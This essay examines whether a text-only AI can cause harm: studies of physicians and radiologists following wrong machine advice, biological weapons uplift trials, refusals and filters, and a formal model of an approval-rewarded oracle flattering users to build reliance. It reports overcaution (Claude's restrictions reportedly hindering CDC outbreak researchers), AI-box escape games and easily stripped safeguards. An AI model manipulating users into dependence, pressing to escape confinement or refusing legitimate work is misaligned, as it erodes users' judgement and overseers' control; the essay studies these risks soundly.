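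However, the questions were hard. Students in a trial run got 47 per cent right, about what they would have got by tossing a coin. The researchers also told participants not to look anything up. The woman at the dam has gauges and manuals, an advantage over somebody arguing about physics from memory. But she can't use a gauge to see what the river will do tomorrow, and if she has already opened the gate, the feedback will come too late to help the people at the campsite.

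When an operator isn't sure, the best decision is often to wait and ask somebody. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which access to AI advice made people less willing to withhold an answer. Most of the advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy, so participants weren't sensibly relying on a good tool. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw gives a possible explanation. Human experts hesitate and sometimes admit they have no answer, which prompts the listener to check, but chatbots seldom do either.

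### Doctors and wrong advice

Of the people studied in this research, doctors are probably the most like trained operators. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from a system built on a language model, along with the medical sources it cited, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

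In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and the system then gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (64.6 per cent). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

A careful person is supposed to read the sources, but most of the errors that got through did so when the sources looked convincing. The numbers are small, though, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. A physician who was already half persuaded may have read the source generously, in which case the apparent support would be partly a result of the change of mind rather than its cause.

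The physicians gave in less often than the people solving puzzles in Shaw and Nave's study, but expertise may not be the only reason. The physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the system's, whereas the puzzle solvers could ask the chatbot first. If committing first helps, a control room could easily make it a rule.

Resistance also left errors uncorrected. When the physicians were wrong and the system was right, they failed to adopt the correct answer in over a third of cases. A dam operator who ignores everything a chatbot tells her avoids its errors but also misses its correct warnings.

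*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with less reassuring results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
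|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but the very experienced radiologists still got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The study used no language model or other working AI system. The radiologists saw only a suggested category, so the figures measure how people respond to a suggestion attributed to a machine. A model that also gives reasons for its answer might mislead people more, or its poor reasoning might reveal the error.

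### Refusals and drastic requests

Many people in these experiments did not accept the AI's views or advice. About half of those who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after an AI system argued for it. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and whether it was set up to give right or wrong answers made no reliable difference to their results. In the first experiment, people followed wrong advice less often if they did well on a short reasoning test and more often if they trusted AI more. Employers select and train the operators of critical systems, which may favour people who check advice, but it may not, because operators also have to follow instructions promptly.

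In tests that AISI reported in August 2026, a software maintainer, whose position is more like an operator's, rejected malicious code. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program, so they routinely turn down bad contributions, and they can read the code before accepting it. Operators who must approve a change before it takes effect have a similar chance to catch a mistake. One refusal can't establish a rate, any more than one lawsuit can, but it deserves as much weight as the single cases in which people gave in.

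The rates from puzzles and skin diseases probably overstate how often operators would do something they recognised as catastrophic. Accepting a wrong diagnosis looks like ordinary work to a doctor. But if a model told the woman at the dam to flood an occupied campsite, she would know the request was monstrous and almost certainly refuse.

But the instruction about spillway gate 3 looks routine to anyone who doesn't know about the campsite. For a request like that, the doctors' results are a better guide to what the operator would do than her horror at the idea of drowning people. Some of the safeguards around launch sites and control rooms, such as a second source of data, matter here because they still work when the operator sees nothing wrong.

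In "AI-box" games, which date from 2002, one person plays a confined AI and asks another to let it out. The second person has sometimes given in, but the games are weak evidence because their transcripts are unpublished.

None of the experiments described here put a trained operator at realistic controls, with the usual procedures and colleagues, and had a model recommend something catastrophic. The persuasion studies used realistic conversations, but their participants were ordinary volunteers. The medical studies tested trained people without an emergency or a patient. Pilots and nuclear plant operators already train in simulators, so researchers could hide one dangerous instruction among many good ones without using real equipment, although the operators would know that nobody could be hurt.

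## Can text alone give a person a dangerous ability?

Some people already want to cause mass harm and wouldn't need a chatbot to persuade them. If such a person lacks only knowledge, a text answer is all they need from the model, and a text-only interface is meant to give answers. The interface can stop the model from ordering supplies or running equipment, but the person can do both without the model.

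Most research on this route concerns biology.

### What the person would still need

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist, leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she calls getting information out of a model "one small step" in a long process. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

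Any of those steps could stop him. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire listed a report of new US rules on such orders. Hands-on skill takes time to learn, and a long project gives other people more chances to notice it.

The developer of a commercial chatbot can also detect a would-be attacker by monitoring conversations. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them. Such research can also have legitimate purposes, so the cases are better evidence that a company can spot worrying conversations than that Anthropic stopped an attack.

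Attacks are also rare because few people want to carry one out, and those who do seldom have the training. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told the newsletter Transformer that most people don't want to do terrorism because "they're busy". The worry is that a model could give the few who do want to the training they lack, so researchers have concentrated on novices.

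### Smith's comparison with search engines

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, Smith accepted that a chatbot could probably teach terrorists to make weapons of mass destruction. He didn't think this mattered, because the model must have learned the method from the web, books or papers, so a determined literature search would have found it anyway. He allowed that terrorists might get their answers twice as fast with a chatbot. He even hoped they would use one, because its made-up facts might make them waste their resources or blow themselves up.

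AI companies have made a similar argument. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the answers their chatbots gave biosecurity experts were publicly available information that doesn't enable real-world harm. The companies acknowledged continuing risks.

But public information isn't equally available to everyone. A determined search works for someone who knows what to look for, can tell a good source from a bad one and can fit the pieces together. Jasper Götting works at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he contrasts typing one question and getting all the information combined with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

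David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, said, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." A search engine is much less likely to do that. But Relman is an expert, so his experience doesn't show that a novice could have used the answers.

Smith also assumed that a model can only repeat what it has read. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 introduced a new mechanism when asked to improve a common laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. This is the company's own report, and the experimental system was simple, but the result counts against Smith's assumption.

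### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can test Smith's claim by giving some people a search engine and others a search engine and a model. The difference between the two groups' results measures the uplift. Without the search-only group, researchers can't tell how much the model added. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, reports University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots for combat operations and weapons engineering. This is good evidence that violent groups use chatbots, but it doesn't show what the militants could have done without them.

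In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the model, so the groups should be similar in every other way. The researchers also choose an *endpoint*, the result that will count as success, before they see the data. Otherwise they could pick whichever result looked most interesting. If $p_M$ is the share of people with a model who succeed and $p_I$ is the share with only the internet, the risk ratio is

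$$RR = \frac{p_M}{p_I}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the success rate.

The answer depends heavily on whether a study measures answering questions or doing the work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured the first in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.5.

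On one test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, novices with models scored 28 per cent, novices with only the internet scored 5 per cent, and experts without models scored 22 per cent. The novices without models had a search engine and plenty of time but still rarely found the answers. These results are strong evidence against Smith's comparison, at least for work on a computer.

One task gives Smith some support. Everyone working on it received the key scientific paper, and people with models then did no better than people without them (53 and 58 per cent). Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper had already removed the need to search for the relevant literature. The result is uncertain, because some models refused to help and the participants' instructions were missing a section. But if the explanation is right, the models' advantage on other tasks came partly from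 the searching that Smith thought a determined person could do alone.

Models are also nearing the top scores on question tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tests' tasks no longer provide useful information about new models, although models have recently improved on the hardest ones. SecureBio tested an unreleased model that outscored every expert on its virology questions. We can't tell from these results whether a beginner with a chatbot could keep a dish of cells alive.

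### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

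Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Participants could also use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once they came out partway through the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help without those filters rather than how much the public versions would have helped. Participants could upload photographs as well as text, but they did the laboratory work themselves.

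The five tasks were measuring liquids, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus commonly used as a research tool, and measuring RNA. Together they resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main endpoint was completing the middle three tasks. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio was 0.79, and chance could easily account for the difference.

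Most of the other results, however, leaned in favour of people with models, who had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Their largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of people without models. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps within the tasks as well, and for 21 of these the completion rate was higher among people with models.

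Because so few people had finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate loss, no effect and a large gain. They put the probability of some improvement at about 85 per cent. This analysis deserves less weight because they chose it after the planned one was uninformative, but its result is consistent with those for the smaller steps.

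Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. It may be hard to learn from text how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean.

### Why the result doesn't show zero uplift

The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, too few to reveal much about the difference between the groups. The 95 per cent interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent both with models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters and with models more than doubling it.

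If the models had doubled the odds of success, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs would detect an effect of that size only 36 per cent of the time.

Very rare outcomes are harder still. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance that nobody succeeds in a group of 77 is

$$(1-p)^{77}.$$

This stays above 5 per cent until $p$ reaches about 3.8 per cent. So even if no one with a model had finished, the trial couldn't have ruled out a success rate of one in 30, which would matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

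The trial may also have underestimated the models. One of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, points out that such a trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it. For instance, four in ten people with models never uploaded a photograph. But people who used the models more didn't do reliably better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much.

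The 5.2 per cent is also not the share of novices who could make a weapon. The researchers supplied a stocked laboratory and most of the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. Participants didn't have to find a dangerous agent, hide the work or release anything.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results. The median prediction was 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the model group. The virologists' predictions were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent.

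After learning the trial's results, the respondents lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When they imagined a later trial in which models raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, they put the chance at 0.7 per cent. These are opinions, but they suggest that the respondents saw novices' lack of skill as one obstacle among several.

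### Was lack of skill the obstacle?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the trial participants' chats and notebooks and found an explanation for the result that doesn't depend on text being unable to teach people to work with their hands. The DNA task began with choosing materials, which could be done entirely on a computer. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials were recorded as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

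Only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent suggested by the original count. Many of the others failed before their manual skill was tested, often after bad advice. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

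Smith's hope that chatbots would waste a terrorist's time was reasonable for the models of mid-2025, but it is unwise to rely on it now. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the older models made, and that they handle badly written questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, though nobody knows yet how much of the improvement would carry over to laboratory work.

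Some hands-on skills are also much harder to learn than others. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. The trial's results fit this estimate fairly well. More than half of the people without models learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but hardly anyone completed the whole sequence.

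A person with some training may be a bigger concern than a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more from a model because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trials of experts working in a laboratory would help settle this, but METR expects them to be much harder to run.

### Newer trials and the developers' own judgements

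Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out during it. METR proposes a trial every six months, separate from the release of any particular model.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest trial by a developer. Novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either Beam or another company's model, Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that the results weren't statistically significant. The design doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because it compared the two models with each other and not with an internet search.

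Anthropic used a control group in its 2025 trials on acquiring biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the results as an uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. The trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates. Those with the model scored 0.64 on a written plan, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but no plan was fully workable. Of these results, the biologists' scores are the closest to the case of a well-resourced group, which could hire such people.

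OpenAI applies additional safeguards to models it rates "High" for biological and chemical capability. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The GPT-5.6 models have the same rating. The rating is a precaution and does not mean that novices can now make weapons.

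All of these are the developers' own judgements. Each company designs the test, decides what score would be worrying and chooses how much to publish. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to find it safe, although Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted safeguards that cost them money and annoyed some customers. There is also less evidence on chemical weapons, since most of the published trials are about biology.

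### Refusals, filters and limits on tools

If the danger is in the answer, a safeguard has to act on the answer. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they add filters, separate programs that check questions or replies and block the dangerous ones. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also monitor accounts and vet the people who want access to advanced abilities. Limits on tools address other harms:

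| Harm | Refusals and filters | Limits on tools |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for dangerous knowledge | Can withhold it | Leave the model free to explain it |
| An agent deletes the wrong files | Unlikely to help, since the command looks ordinary | Can put the files out of reach |
| An email contains hidden instructions | May catch them | Restrict what the model can do if it follows them |
| An agent starts a dangerous project by itself | May interrupt it | Can block purchases and experiments |

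Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

Removing tools helps a little against a malicious user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that software which lets a model plan and use outside programs can make the model more capable, and can even produce help the model alone would have refused.

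Refusals are hard to get right. *BioTIER* (2026) tests which biological topics models refuse to discuss when asked directly, but it doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anyone do the work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90 per cent of the people with models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards, but they were answering test questions, some of which may have looked harmless. The researchers suggest that a plausible wrong answer might deter an attacker better than a refusal, which would prompt him to try elsewhere. However, the wrong answer would also mislead any honest scientist who asked the same thing.

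Blocking too much also does harm. According to Digital Trends, Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

All these safeguards work best when the developer runs the model. Guerra's team at RAND tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found them roughly as capable as the leading commercial ones. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Someone who has done that can use the model without filters or account monitoring. RAND therefore proposes three defences besides controlling information: keeping attackers from getting the necessary DNA and RNA, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack quickly enough to trace who did it.

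## Does the protection weaken as people come to rely on the model?

Most experiments on whether people follow a model's advice lasted minutes or hours, but an operator might consult the same chatbot on every shift for years. In the worked example with invented numbers, readers carried out a harmful instruction one time in 100, which led to about one harmful event every two years. If readers came to follow 47 per cent of such instructions and the other figures stayed the same, there would be about 24 events a year, even though the interface was still text-only.

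Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks what limits how much power a person can lose to an adviser that can only talk. The adviser in his mathematical model is an *oracle*, an AI system designed only to answer questions. Oberman accepts the common view that an oracle is safe because people can ignore it, but only for a single exchange. He points out that the share of advice a person follows can change over a long relationship. For example, a driver with a new navigation assistant checks its routes at first. It is usually right, so he stops checking, and a year later he still wants to go to the same places but can't find the way without it.

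### A model of growing reliance

In each round of Oberman's model, the oracle sends one message and the person takes one action. The person either does what the message directs or does what they would have done anyway, and reliance is how often they follow the message. Some messages increase reliance, for example by flattering the person or encouraging them to ask again, and it may fade when such messages stop.

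The first equation describes what happens in the world:

$$P_{\text{next}} = (1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0 + \varepsilon_t\,D.$$

Here $P_{\text{next}}$ gives the probability of each possible next situation, such as a new water level and new gate settings at the dam. $T_0$ gives those probabilities if the woman on duty acts on her own judgement, and $D$ if she follows the message. Her reliance in round $t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, a number from 0 to 1.

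Reliance then changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\delta$ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round and $\eta$ is how strongly the message builds reliance. The factor $1-\varepsilon_t$ is the room left for growth, so each message adds less when reliance is already high. If her reliance is 0.20, $\delta$ is 0.02 and $\eta$ is 0.01, her reliance in the next round is 0.204. If every message builds reliance at the same strength, it settles at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$, which here is one third.

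When $\varepsilon$ is 0, the woman ignores the oracle. When it is 1, she carries out every message, so the oracle has almost direct access to the gate, except that her hands move it instead of its motor.

Oberman measures a person's power by what they could still guarantee for themselves if the oracle sent the worst possible messages:

$$W = \max_{\text{person's plan}}\ \min_{\text{oracle's plan}}\ V.$$

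The person's plan covers the rounds in which they don't follow the advice, and the oracle's plan covers its messages. $V$ is the total value, by the person's own standards, of what happens at a given level of reliance, with later rounds counting for less.

He proves that $W$ never rises as reliance grows, provided that the oracle can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. An oracle with more influence can produce the same results as one with less, because it can use its extra influence to recommend what people would have done without it, and it can also produce results that the weaker oracle can't. A chatbot that writes free text easily meets the condition on recommendations.

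This is a worst-case measure, so a person can lose power without anything going wrong. If a chatbot always recommends what the woman at the dam would have done anyway, the dam runs as before. But if a faulty update changed the chatbot's recommendations, she would be less likely to overrule them than she was in her first week.

### Why a reward for approval can favour reliance

Oberman next asks when an oracle that earns reward from users' approval would build reliance. The oracle can send either a plain answer, which is as useful as possible and builds no reliance, or a reliance-building message, which is a little less useful. At the dam, a plain answer might be "The level is steady, so keep gate 3 closed." A reliance-building message might be "You've handled this well. Keep gate 3 closed, and check with me before you ring anyone."

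Both messages recommend what she would have done anyway, so a filter that blocked only messages likely to change her next action would let the flattering one through.

The reward in each round is

$$r(m,\varepsilon) = q(m) + \alpha\varepsilon,$$

where $m$ is the message and $q(m)$ is the approval that its content earns. A reliance-building message earns $c$ less than a plain answer. The term $\alpha\varepsilon$ is extra approval that comes from reliance itself, because a user who already defers to the oracle questions the same answer less and rates it more highly. Giving up $c$ now can therefore bring in more approval later.

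Whether this pays depends on how much later approval counts. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. Starting from no reliance, one reliance-building message adds $\eta$ to reliance and so $\alpha\eta$ to the approval in the next round. The gain then shrinks each round through fading and discounting, and its total value is

$$\frac{\gamma\alpha\eta}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

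The message pays for itself if this exceeds $c$, which happens when $\gamma$ is above the threshold

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}.$$

At or below the threshold, the best policy is always to give plain answers, and any existing reliance fades or stays where it is. Above it, building reliance pays at first but brings in less as the room for growth shrinks. The gain no longer covers the cost once reliance reaches

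$$\hat{\varepsilon} = 1 - \frac{c\,(1-\gamma(1-\delta))}{\alpha\eta\gamma}.$$

If reliance doesn't fade, the best policy is to send reliance-building messages in every round until reliance reaches $\hat{\varepsilon}$, and plain answers after that. If it does fade, Oberman has no general formula for the best policy, but in the cases he computed, building reliance stopped mattering at a level below $\hat{\varepsilon}$.

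### The example of 15 and 16 rounds

Oberman's main example sets $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0$. A reliance-building message costs a tenth of a point of approval and, at first, raises reliance by one percentage point, which never fades. The threshold is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{0.1}{0.01 + 0.1} \approx 0.909.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the reward looks far enough ahead for building reliance to pay. The first such message eventually returns 0.19 points of approval for the 0.1 it cost. The stopping level is

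$$\hat{\varepsilon} = 1 - \frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.95} \approx 0.47.$$

Now suppose that the relationship ends after a fixed number of rounds and the next one starts from zero reliance. A message can then earn back its cost only within the session. Oberman shows that building reliance pays only if the session lasts longer than

$$\tau^* = 1 + \frac{\ln \hat{\varepsilon}}{\ln \gamma} \approx 15.6 \text{ rounds}.$$

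In a 15-round session, the first reliance-building message would gain about 0.097 points, slightly less than it would lose. With one more round, the gain rises to about 0.102 points, which exceeds the loss. The best policy therefore starts building reliance only when the session is extended from 15 rounds to 16.

The switch is less dramatic than it sounds, because in a session of 16 rounds only the opening message pays. A second one would have too little time left, so reliance reaches just 0.01. Applying the same equations to longer sessions gives these results:

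| Length of session | Reliance-building messages that pay | Reliance they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 1% |
| 30 rounds | 12 | 11% |
| 100 rounds | 54 | 42% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

An operator who asked ten questions a shift would reach the last row in her seventh shift. If $\gamma$ were 0.99 instead of 0.95, the stopping level would be about 90 per cent, and she would reach that level in her 23rd shift.

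### What a check, a cap and a reset can guarantee

Oberman compares three safeguards. A *one-time check* measures how much influence the oracle has when a company deploys it. A *cap* keeps reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. A *memory reset* returns reliance to a starting level after a set number of rounds.

The one-time check fails in Oberman's model because the conversation changes reliance after the check has measured it. Reliance can rise from zero on the first day to 47 per cent after 64 rounds without any message breaking the rule. Oberman proves that the starting level of reliance alone gives no useful limit on the eventual loss. For any limit short of losing everything, some value of $\gamma$ eventually pushes the loss beyond it.

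Part of this result is true almost by definition, because the check allows each message to shift behaviour by as much as the person's *current* reliance, and no message can shift it by more than that. Measuring reliance every month and comparing it with a fixed limit would be a different check, and Oberman leaves safeguards that adapt in this way to other work.

A cap does give a guarantee. If reliance never exceeds $\bar{\varepsilon}$, the guaranteed value a person loses from any point onwards is at most

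$$\frac{\bar{\varepsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The total value at stake is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cap of 5 per cent, the limit on the loss is 5 out of a possible 10, so even with a small cap the person could lose half of what they care about. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the same cap gives a limit of 20 out of 20, so it guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be far smaller. In Oberman's simplest example, it is 5 per cent of the value in each round.

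If people's reliance were capped above its current level, an oracle that benefits from reliance would still have an incentive to increase it up to the cap.

A reset instead reduces the oracle's incentive to build reliance. In the numerical example, if reliance is wiped every 15 rounds, the oracle's best policy is never to try to build any. But the reset doesn't limit what happens within a session if the oracle builds reliance for some other reason. At a strength of 0.01 per message, reliance could still reach 13 per cent by the last of 15 rounds, or 57 per cent if it started at 50 per cent.

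To add up the damage, Oberman splits the total loss into

$$\text{loss} = \text{displacement} + \text{lost guarantee} - \text{credit for helping}.$$

Displacement is harm from changes the advice has already made to the world, such as a flooded campsite. The lost guarantee is what the person can no longer be sure of achieving from here. The credit applies when the oracle's advice is better for the person than the worst it could have given. A cap limits the lost guarantee, but no safeguard in the paper undoes displacement, so the campsite stays flooded even if the operator stops relying on the oracle.

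Irreversible harm can also build up under a very strict cap. Suppose that the woman at the dam follows the oracle only 1 per cent of the time, and it directs her to open the gate in every round. The chance that she still hasn't opened it after 100 rounds is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

In reality she would probably become suspicious long before the hundredth request, but in Oberman's model her reliance never falls in response to bad advice.

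### How well do the assumptions fit real users?

Oberman calls his equation for reliance a caricature. He didn't estimate its numbers from real users, and changing them can move the boundary between 15 and 16 rounds a long way. If a reliance-building message lowered approval by 0.05 points instead of 0.1, it would be worthwhile in sessions of 7 rounds. If 5 per cent of reliance faded each round, the threshold for $\gamma$ would rise to about 0.952, and building reliance would never be worthwhile at $\gamma = 0.95$. The example is therefore not a sound basis for setting a session limit for a real chatbot.

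The sign of the cost $c$ matters even more. If people also like the messages that build reliance best, as the approval ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study hint, a system gives up nothing by sending them. The threshold then falls to zero, and shorter sessions no longer remove the incentive. Oberman's account of a patient system that sacrifices approval may therefore be too optimistic, since an impatient system might send the same messages for an immediate reward.

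Oberman's model also assumes that the chatbot is rewarded for approval. If a developer instead rewarded it for correctly predicting tomorrow's reservoir level, complimenting the operator would earn it nothing. If reliance adds no approval ($\alpha$ is zero), the incentive in Oberman's model disappears.

Even with a reward for approval, real systems may not give enough weight to future rewards. Oberman connects $\gamma$ with memory, the length of the relationship and how long the system stays in use. But if training scores each reply separately, $\gamma$ is effectively zero during training, and giving the finished chatbot a longer memory doesn't change what its training rewarded. A company could still introduce a longer-term incentive by testing two versions of a chatbot and keeping the one with more subscribers after six months. That selects for whatever brings people back, which might include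 reliance.

In Oberman's equation, reliance depends on how the oracle writes, not on whether its advice is right. He chose this so that his guarantees would hold however good or bad the advice was. But it means a plain, correct answer builds no reliance, whereas the driver in his own illustration stopped checking because the assistant was usually right. Real reliance probably grows faster than the equation implies when a chatbot is good, and may grow more slowly when it is bad, at least if people find out about the mistakes, as some participants did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

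People can also learn from advice without following it. Oberman's example is a driver who sees the recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route. The woman at the dam might likewise leave gate 3 closed but wonder why the chatbot suggested opening it, and go to look at the gauge. Oberman shows that someone who can use messages in this way never has less guaranteed power than someone who can't. It is an open question whether that person's power also falls steadily as reliance grows.

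Finally, a single number doesn't show which tasks a person relies on the model for. An operator may let a chatbot write all her reports but never let it choose a gate setting. If reports are half her work, her reliance is 0.5, but the chatbot poses no danger to the campsite. Another operator with the same score might decide every routine setting herself and turn to the chatbot only in emergencies.

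### Loss of skill

Reliance can do harm even when there is no incentive to build it. People lose skills they don't practise, so an operator who follows even an honest and accurate chatbot may become worse at working without it. Oberman calls this *atrophy*. In his notation, $T_0$ describes what the person achieves alone, and atrophy makes it worse over time. He holds $T_0$ fixed in his proofs and says neither a cap nor a reset deals with the problem.

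Some invented figures show how a reset could even make things worse. Suppose that the chatbot gives the right gate setting 99 per cent of the time. The woman at the dam gets it right 95 per cent of the time when she starts and 80 per cent after several years of leaning on the chatbot. She follows the chatbot for 47 per cent of her decisions and makes the rest alone. The share she gets right is

$$0.47 \times 0.99 + 0.53 \times 0.95 \approx 0.97$$

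with her original skill, and

$$0.47 \times 0.99 + 0.53 \times 0.80 \approx 0.89$$

after the decline. If somebody then resets her reliance to zero, she makes every decision with her weakened skill and gets only 80 per cent right. Her errors rise from 11 in 100 to 20 in 100.

At that point she would be sensible to follow the chatbot more, because it is better than she is. She would then get even less practice. This cycle can occur without any flattery, and a company could truthfully report that its product improves operators' decisions.

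Losing skills through reliance on the model would also weaken the argument that people are always free to ignore a text-only system. A user who had lost her skills could still close the chat window at any time, but she might not know what to do next. She would also be less likely to notice the rare bad instruction, because she needs her own judgement to recognise a wrong answer.

### From one person to institutions

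An institution can rely on a model less than its members do if several of them must agree and they judge independently. This protection shrinks when the same habit or persuasive summary sways everybody, as when colleagues all check an instruction by asking the same chatbot. Oberman's guarantees cover one person and one adviser, so they don't establish what happens to a ministry or a country.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. They call this *gradual disempowerment*. As AI replaces human work and thought, companies and governments need people less and have weaker reasons to serve them. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another. For example, a government that no longer depends on taxing its citizens' wages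 has less reason to protect their jobs.

Some of this could happen through a text-only interface. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, quotes a passage in which politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A minister would still sign each law, just as the operator still opens the gate. Chatbots also don't need access to other systems to supply much of what people read.

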